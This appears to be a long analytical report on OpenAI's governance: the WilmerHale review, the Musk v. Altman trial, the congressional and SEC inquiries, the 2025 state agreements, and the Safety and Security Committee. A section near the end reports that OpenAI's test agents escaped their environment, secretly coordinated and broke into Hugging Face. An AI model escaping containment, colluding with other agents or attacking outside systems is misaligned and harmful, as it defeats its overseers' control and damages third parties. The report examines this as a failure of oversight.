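| WorldCom, 2003 | A special committee of the board | The company was bankrupt and under federal investigation | A report of more than 300 pages |
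| Stanford's president, 2023 | The university's trustees | He faced public allegations about his research | A detailed report |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Two directors who had joined after the dismissal | The chief executive had already returned | A summary of about 400 words |
| Alaska's investment, 2026 | The state's governor | The official who signed the deal had left the post | A report with a factual account and analysis |

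Enron and WorldCom had much less to lose by publishing their reports. Their executives had gone, their shares were nearly worthless, and prosecutors were already collecting the evidence. OpenAI was a growing private company with a chief executive it wanted to keep. Nobody had accused Altman of a fraud on that scale, so it would be unfair to expect a report as long as theirs.

In October 2025, Alaska Governor Michael Dunleavy asked WilmerHale to examine how the state's revenue department came to commit $75 million to a private fund. He released the results in January 2026, according to WilmerHale (2026). The firm therefore produced a publishable account in about the time it spent on the OpenAI review. But Dunleavy was a public official looking into a former commissioner's decision, and he had political reasons to be open. WilmerHale's client decides what to publish, so the difference in disclosure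 reflects the choices of Dunleavy and OpenAI's committee more than anything about the firm.

OpenAI's committee had legitimate legal reasons for caution. Peters Brovner's *Reporting the Results of an Internal Corporate Investigation* notes that some investigators report orally to avoid creating a document that could come out in a lawsuit. Musk had sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, eight days before the committee announced the results. His lawyers would have had an obvious reason to seek a document listing every occasion on which Altman might have misled someone. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law before the review ended that companies generally do not benefit from publicizing such findings.

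A detailed report could also have harmed witnesses. Employees had spoken about a chief executive who was still their boss, and colleagues might have recognized them even if the report didn't name them. Altman was entitled to some fairness too, since an accusation in a law firm's report can damage someone who has no chance to contest it.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are weaker reasons for having no written report. Attorney-client privilege would normally have protected a confidential report to the directors, as long as the committee controlled who received copies. Each new director could then have read the same findings, and there would be no dispute now about who was told what.

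Farrow points out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to demand the documents behind the review. They might get little, because Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal records such as minutes and materials given to the board. Minutes of oral briefings may record only that lawyers gave advice. The committee also belonged to the nonprofit's board, and shareholders in the business may have no right to the nonprofit's records.

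OpenAI could also have published more than it did without releasing witnesses' names or its lawyers' advice. For example, the committee could have listed the main accusations and said whether WilmerHale found each one supported, unsupported or impossible to resolve. That would have put some of OpenAI's legal privilege at risk, but Park, the UCLA professor, had warned in December 2023 that secrecy could make OpenAI look as though it had something to hide.

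The board may still be able to repair part of this by asking WilmerHale, which presumably kept its notes and documents, to write up its findings for every director who has no conflict of interest. Altman, who is now a director, should have no part in that decision.

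## OpenAI's board before a court and Congress

Elon Musk, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, were not parties to the November 2023 settlement. Each later sought evidence that OpenAI had not released. Musk obtained the most. He lost his lawsuit in May 2026 because he had sued too late, but by then former directors had explained under oath why they dismissed Altman.

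### The founders' quarrel over control

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Brockman, Sutskever and others, and Musk provided most of the early money. When Altman asked him that year for $30 million over five years, Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit to develop AI safely for humanity. Musk eventually gave $38 million, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

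By 2017 OpenAI needed billions of dollars, and its founders were arguing about how to raise the money. They considered creating a for-profit company but disagreed about whether Musk should have "unilateral control" of it. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors Musk had wanted to own more than half of the company and had tried to merge OpenAI with his carmaker, Tesla. Altman testified that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Musk reportedly answered that maybe it should pass to his children.

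A majority stake would have let Musk replace the new company's directors, as Google could at DeepMind. The founders could have split the votes evenly and given a tie-breaking seat to someone both sides accepted. But Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decision when it was not obvious to others. If so, Musk would have had little reason to accept a tie-breaker.

Altman was a defendant and had wanted to be chief executive, so his account calls for some caution. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, had less obvious reason to side with him. He testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

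Musk left the board in February 2018, writing that he would keep paying OpenAI's rent and support the nonprofit "in spirit". OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary the following year.

Musk also had a personal connection to Shivon Zilis, a later OpenAI director who joined his lawsuit as a plaintiff in November 2024. His lawyers described it as "at times a romantic relationship". In a pretrial order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed questions about the relationship because it was relevant to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a "conduit" between Musk and OpenAI. The stock exchange's test of independence concerns a director's ties to the company, so it could easily miss a tie to a founder who has left.

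### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and then filed a new case in federal court on 5 August. He accused Altman and Brockman of taking his donations for a charity and turning it into a business that enriched them, and he accused Microsoft of helping.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned reorganization while Musk's lawsuit continued. She considered it "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she still thought the public interest justified an early trial on that claim. She did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

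Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit one has no right to) were the two claims that remained for the 2026 trial, according to Fortune (2026). Musk wanted the court to return OpenAI to a nonprofit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and have about $130 billion paid to the nonprofit. If the judge had granted all of this, she would have overruled the new board, which had expressed full confidence in both men in March 2024.

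Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that both sides agreed to the judge's proposal to split the trial in two and use an advisory jury. The jurors would hear the evidence on liability and give their opinion, but the judge would decide. If Musk won the first phase, a second would deal with remedies.

### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The verdict form had eight questions, the first of which concerned whether Musk had sued in time. He could succeed only if he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

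Musk said he realized what had happened only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The defendants answered that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the three-year limit expired. They also argued that he had never attached conditions specific enough to create a trust.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that both claims had been filed too late. They did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench and said a short written ruling would follow. She thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

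Law360 reported that the jury had cleared OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The jury found them not liable, but neither it nor the judge decided whether the accusations were true. Musk had a point when he complained that he had lost "on a calendar technicality", but the verdict did not support his claim that Altman and Brockman had unquestionably stolen a charity.

The court did not decide whether the old directors were right to dismiss Altman or the new ones right to keep him, since neither group was on trial. Musk's lawyers used the events of November 2023 mainly as evidence that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and that Microsoft had too much influence. The judge had kept most of the evidence about WilmerHale's work from the jury, so the quality of the board's investigation might have gone unexamined even if Musk had won completely.

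Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing that appeal and a possible further phase in the trial court on his antitrust claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he might struggle on appeal, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn factual findings.

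Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury can make the outcome more legitimate but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with the higher court. Because the jury in Musk's case was advisory, his appeal would concern the judge's decision. If he won, he would probably get another chance to prove his claims rather than an order removing Altman.

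### What former directors said under oath

In its summary of WilmerHale's findings, OpenAI attributed Altman's dismissal to a "breakdown in trust". At the trial, the people who had lost trust in Altman explained why.

Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote that this behavior was reducing trust and productivity. Sutskever testified that he later signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He could have signed for that reason and still believed everything in the memo, though his signature had looked like a retraction in 2023.

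Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors' deliberations began when Sutskever confided his concerns. Jurors also watched parts of McCauley's deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she sorted the directors' concerns into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior and a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

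McCauley joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a nonprofit structure designed to resist pressure from investors. But she said it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Although investors could not remove her, she depended on the chief executive to tell her what was happening inside the company.

Altman rejected this description, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Both sides' sworn accounts are now public, but because the jurors resolved the case on the time limit, they never had to decide whom they believed.

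Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more specific allegation that OpenAI's summary of the review had not mentioned. He said that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, said that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, and could not himself say whether Altman had made a false statement.

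Again on the facts Molo asked him to assume, Schizer also thought that the nonprofit had given up significant value in two deals without properly assessing what it got in return. The deals were Microsoft's 2023 investment, made under the old board, and the 2025 reorganization, made under the rebuilt board. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson replied that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion and asked whether the nonprofit lacked money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more money.

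In his closing argument, Molo said the OpenAI Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and that they worked mainly on grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. If so, the nonprofit's directors had almost no staff of their own to check what the company told them.

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, was troubled by the choice of new directors after Altman's return. She testified that they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for artificial general intelligence, and she left. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily need it.

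### Altman's investments and the audit committee

Altman's investments outside OpenAI are a test of the rebuilt board, because the old directors had complained about them. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that those directors had known little about his holdings and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review directors' and officers' possible conflicts of interest, including Altman's.

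OpenAI disclosed no details about the committee, according to a letter that the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent to Altman on 8 May. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's committee can block deals or only advise on them, or whether Altman must report every investment to it. These powers matter because the sums are large: Musk's lawyers presented evidence that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion developer Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras. Both have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

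The proposed Helion investment illustrates such a conflict, because OpenAI had reason to bargain for a low price while existing shareholders stood to gain from a high one. Altman put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a price that would have valued the company at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. OpenAI's money would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, but an existing stake worth $1 billion at the old valuation would have been worth about $6 billion on paper, ignoring dilution.

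The proposal could still have made sense for OpenAI. The company needs a great deal of electricity, and Altman may have understood Helion's prospects better than most investors. Disinterested directors could have approved it, but they would have needed an independent estimate of Helion's value, and Altman would have had to stay out of the negotiations.

Some OpenAI employees found the proposal unnerving and reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. Their caution is understandable at a company already fighting a lawsuit, but a committee that depends on employees to point out problems will learn less if they are afraid to write anything down. It is unclear whether the audit committee reviewed the proposal. If it did and insisted on different terms, the new system worked, but if the proposal stalled for other reasons, we learn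 little about the committee.

The trial also revealed financial ties between Altman and Brockman. Brockman held shares in two start-ups that Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, in addition to a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion. He had chaired the board until the day it dismissed Altman. If he already had these interests then, he had a financial reason, besides his job and their friendship, to avoid a quarrel with Altman.

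### The inquiry in Congress

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the Oversight Committee, wrote that he was investigating whether executives used nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which they held shares. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing and all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and its policies on conflicts of interest.

Comer asked to hear from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer with oversight of the audit committee. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* incorrectly described this as a demand that Altman testify. Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena. He addressed it to Altman, whose conflicts were in question, although the board's chair or the head of the audit committee would have been a more natural choice.

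Neither OpenAI nor the House committee appears to have disclosed what OpenAI provided, and the committee has not published any findings. The inquiry could end without a conclusion because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and the next committee would have to decide whether to continue it. In the Musk case, OpenAI and Altman denied wrongdoing.

An individual member of Congress can ask a company for records by letter but cannot compel it to hand them over. In a separate exchange, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI in August 2026 about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published his reply, which called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he wanted. A committee can subpoena records, though Comer had not done so when he wrote.

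Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* reports that several Republican state attorneys general also raised Altman's investments in writing with the SEC's chairman and urged the agency to act. Their request was not itself a state investigation, and it was separate from the work of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reached agreements with OpenAI over its reorganization in 2025. The Decoder reported that officials warned self-dealing could hurt state pension funds and ordinary savers, who would own OpenAI shares through index funds once the company was listed. No SEC action in response has become public.

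Raw Story accused Republicans of pursuing Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments. Comer's questions about the audit committee were reasonable, even if politicians may well choose their targets for partisan reasons. But a congressional committee's priorities change with elections, so it can't reliably supervise any one company.

### The SEC's inquiry into 2023

The SEC had begun looking at OpenAI much earlier, sending the company a subpoena in December 2023, the month the special committee hired WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024). The agency was studying Altman's internal communications and asked senior officials to preserve documents. It can enforce the law against misleading investors even at a private company, and its staff can compel witnesses to testify.

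Some people familiar with the inquiry saw it as a predictable response to the old board's announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid. One said the SEC had not identified any particular statement of his as misleading, OODA Loop reported. The old directors had accused Altman of misleading them, not investors, but their public accusation gave the regulator reason to check whether he had misled investors too. Future boards that dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty may say even less publicly as a result.

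In early 2024, GZERO Media's *OpenAI's Altman incident under investigation* suggested that the SEC and WilmerHale might soon reveal why the directors had removed Altman. OpenAI published a short summary of WilmerHale's review. It is unclear how the SEC's inquiry ended, and the agency has announced no charges. The SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone, so the absence of charges could mean that it found investors had been told the truth, lacked evidence, or chose to pursue other cases. None of these outcomes would establish whether Altman had been candid with the board.

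### How public inquiries compare with a private review

| | WilmerHale review | *Musk v. Altman* | SEC inquiry | House inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel evidence | None over former directors or staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, by subpoena |
| Time taken | Three months | 21 months from federal filing to verdict | Unclear | Began by May 2026 |
| What the public received | A short summary | Testimony and many exhibits | No official findings | The committee's letter |
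| Strongest likely remedy | Dismissal by the board | Removal, money and a new structure | A civil or administrative case | New legislation |
| Known result | The board kept Altman | Claims dismissed as too late | No announced charges | No published findings |

The court could compel more evidence than WilmerHale could, but it could not consider everything it obtained. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former executive's social media posts about leaving OpenAI as hearsay. Someone conducting a private investigation could have read the posts and asked the former executive to explain them. She also let the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify about AI's risks and the strong incentives to build it anyway, but did not let him give his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic.

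She also kept the trial away from AI safety, even when jurors sent in questions about it. She said the case was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, and that a trial over AI damaging humanity might come one day, but "that is not this trial." Her decision was legally sound and kept the trial to three weeks. It also meant that the trial addressed only in passing whether OpenAI's board could control a dangerous technology, which was the main concern for some people.

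The total cost of the lawsuit is not public, but Schizer, one of several experts, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified. Few former employees could pay for a case like this, and few would have a legal claim to bring. Musk was the richest person in the world and had given OpenAI millions. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company too.

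WilmerHale's review was much faster than Musk's lawsuit. His claims reached a jury sooner than the judge had first expected, but by then Altman had been back in charge for two and a half years. Investors had put in more money and OpenAI had completed its reorganization, so a court would have found it harder to reverse what had happened. A private review can reach a board while it can still act on the findings, if the directors have not already made up their minds.

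The trial's main advantage was that it was public. From 4 May anyone could listen live (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026) and judge the witnesses for themselves. Employees may be more candid in private interviews with a law firm than on a public broadcast, but the public then has to trust whoever summarizes what they said.

None of the public bodies could easily have dealt with the old directors' complaint about Altman. The court needed a valid claim about Musk's donations, the SEC could act only if an investor had been misled, and Congress could write laws but not dismiss a chief executive. Lying to a board may be a good reason to dismiss someone even if it is not an offense that these bodies could punish. Only OpenAI's directors could decide whether Altman kept his job, and they had already declared their confidence in him.

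## OpenAI's directors and safety committee under agreements with two states

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Most of these concern who controls the business and how it makes safety decisions. The attorneys general obtained lasting promises about how OpenAI's board would work without going to trial. Musk, Congress and the SEC had not obtained such promises.

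### Why a nonprofit answers to the states

Shareholders can sue the directors of an ordinary company or vote them out, but a charity has beneficiaries instead of shareholders. As Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the OpenAI Charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Humanity as a whole cannot sue, but under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

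Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a for-profit company. That December, OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three people from advocacy groups, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

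In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. By then OpenAI had changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. The office of Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, says this happened after she and Bonta pressed for it.

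Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the new terms. Bonta's office investigated for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta signed a memorandum promising not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate, but neither formally approved the deal. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth $130 billion.

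### Control of the company's board

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, called Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that, under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director too, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

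If every share carried one vote, the Foundation's 26% would make this difficult, because holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to vote to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. But OpenAI may issue more shares, and if the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, about three-quarters of the rest would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement. Even so, directors may act differently if they expect to lose their seats for annoying investors, rather than only for annoying the Foundation.

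The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or take certain steps that would weaken the Class N shares. The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its own appointment rights. The same notice requirement applies to moving either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, but three weeks should be long enough to ask a court to intervene.

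The Foundation has all these powers only while it keeps its Class N shares, and the memorandum does not stop its board from giving up those shares. The arrangement therefore protects the Foundation from investors better than it protects the public from the Foundation's directors.

### Independence and the rule on profit

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this test, much as boards do under the stock exchange's rules. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. The memorandum doesn't set a similar test for the Foundation's board.

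It does require some separation between the two boards. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must be a Foundation director and may not sit on the company's board. At least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025.

On safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than the law for ordinary public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit with other interests.

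If delaying a model by three months made it safer but cost the company $5 billion, the directors would not be allowed to count that as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the money would have paid for safety research, or that a less careful competitor would take the lead, because both arguments concern the mission. A director who mainly wanted the revenue could make the same arguments, and a court would struggle to determine the director's real motive.

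The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not clearly cover other decisions where money and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The group also worries about the Foundation's incentives. Besides its stake, the Foundation holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

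### Who can enforce the commitments

| Commitment | Who can act on it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board; the attorneys general if that board neglects its duties |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's board decides who qualifies; the attorneys general can dispute its decision |
| Two Foundation directors stay off the company's board | The attorneys general |
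| The Foundation gives notice of major changes | The attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The Foundation, by removing directors; probably shareholders, by suing; the attorneys general, through the Foundation |
| The committee can hold back a release | The committee, under a contract between the Foundation and the company; the attorneys general |

The two attorneys general appear in every row of the table. Shareholders have little reason to sue directors for caring too much about profit, and OpenAI's staff and users are not parties to the agreements. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. That makes it much harder to abandon than DeepMind Health's promises, which Google could drop once it reorganized the unit.

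A committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law would not otherwise require. But the discussions in the meetings are private, and an attorney general has many other cases. Enforcement of the promises will depend on how much Bonta, Jennings and their successors care about them. Attorneys general elsewhere, including the Republicans who wrote to the SEC about Altman's investments, have also taken an interest, but they have no rights under these agreements.

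### How the safety committee changed

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory group that could make recommendations to OpenAI's full board. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and the chief executive, Altman, as the other members. All four already sat on the board.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who both worked on AI safety, had left OpenAI earlier that month. Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products". Taylor chaired the committee, although Fortune (2024) described it as a new team that Altman would lead, formed weeks after he had dismantled the old one. The committee's four directors also could not do the work of a research team. But the criticism of Altman's membership was fair, because he would have been reviewing decisions made under his own management.

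Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June. Zico Kolter, the head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, followed in August, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September, OpenAI turned the committee into an independent oversight body with Kolter as chair, according to The Decoder. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, while Altman and Taylor left.

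The board set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The memorandum quotes part of it, which gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". It also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

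As chair, Kolter can attend, but not vote at, every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever information its directors regularly get. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But the agreements also made those powers harder to take away, because the Foundation must now notify Bonta before materially changing them.

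The memorandum does not require similar notice before the Foundation changes the committee's members. It names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee him a set term. The Foundation's board could presumably replace him with another, less demanding director who is not on the company's board, without changing the committee's legal authority.

### Has it ever held back a release?

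The committee has delayed releases at least twice. Kolter declined to say whether it had when O'Brien asked in 2025, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, but he answered under oath at the Musk trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him from the transcript as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

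This is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever the company proposes. Kolter did not identify the models, and OpenAI has not disclosed how long the delays lasted or what changed as a result. The company may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for things the company was willing to give. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

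The most prominent delay came that August, when OpenAI slowed development of its unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the company, acting under the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for testing dangerous models. The article does not mention the committee, though it may have been involved. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

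The company's decision is encouraging in one way, because a committee of part-time directors should not have to force every delay. But the rules were not ready for a model like Astra. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework had last changed in April 2025 and contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, which OpenAI was supposed to write before a model reached that level. The framework also still omitted the committee's power to halt a release.

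### The limits of control over releases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

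The models caused this damage before OpenAI released them, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee's authority over "model development" should also cover internal tests, but the committee would have needed to know about the warning signs in time. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them. The company gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards.

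Not For Private Gain describes the incident as a possible breach of the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, but the public evidence doesn't establish a breach. Engineers can underestimate a danger without thinking about shareholders, and the rule binds directors, who may not have known about the test. The incident is stronger evidence that the committee lacked information than that anyone put profit first.

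A committee can get more information if it has its own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. When a lawyer at the trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation does not run a laboratory, but his answer left out the committee, which exists to check whether the company ensures safety.

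The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the Foundation's directors can get the committee more help if it is short. The disadvantage of borrowing employees is that they would be checking colleagues and might later return to working for them. The Foundation has more than enough money to hire its own experts instead.

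Employees can also write to the committee themselves, as three safety researchers did after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation

On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation made clear that he is a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so he can hear what the company's directors discuss but not help decide it. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* wrongly reported that he would be a director of both the company and its nonprofit. The agreements promised observer rights only to the committee's chair, so OpenAI went slightly beyond them by giving Christiano those rights.

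Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgments of its answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the Foundation, he was also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. At the center, he recuses himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing himself from every evaluation makes sense because a rival's test results could also matter to OpenAI. However, the government loses his help with evaluations, which had been part of his work there.

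In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think AI companies, including OpenAI, were on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He worried most that AI could soon automate AI research and improve very quickly, before anyone knew how to make it reliably safe.

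He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked people to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment alone is not evidence that OpenAI has become safer, but it gives the committee a member who is likely to recognize a serious problem and has already said publicly how worried he is.

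In replies on the forum LessWrong to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), one critic who shares his worries said that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with little integrity. The critic expected Christiano to be less honest in public about AI companies from then on. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up speaking freely in return for influence inside a company like OpenAI, while others stay independent and speak openly.

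A more specific complaint concerned the standard agreement Christiano signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which barred former employees from disparaging the company. He had never said publicly that he signed it, and one commenter took this as a sign that he might not speak out when he needed to. Christiano gave a detailed explanation, which at least one questioner found reasonable, and said he holds no OpenAI shares. That removes one financial motive, but a director's duty of confidentiality may restrict what he can say as much as the old agreement did.

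### Did the appointment meet the deadline?

OpenAI almost certainly met this commitment within the year. Delaware's version calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano are two such directors, and Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline.

California's wording is less clear. Under its agreement, "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to the date of the agreement, someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the company's board, and appointing a newcomer would not count. If it refers to whoever is a director when the year ends, Christiano qualifies. The second reading fits Delaware's text and the rule's apparent purpose of having more Foundation directors with no vote at the company.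 Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site very critical of OpenAI, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though it calls this the bare minimum.

OpenAI waited more than ten months to choose Christiano, so for most of the first year Kolter was the only director who did not owe duties to both organizations. The delay also makes it hard to know whether OpenAI chose Christiano mainly because of the deadline, the Hugging Face attack or his expertise. His selection still goes beyond the agreements, which did not require a background in safety.

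### Nine directors on both boards

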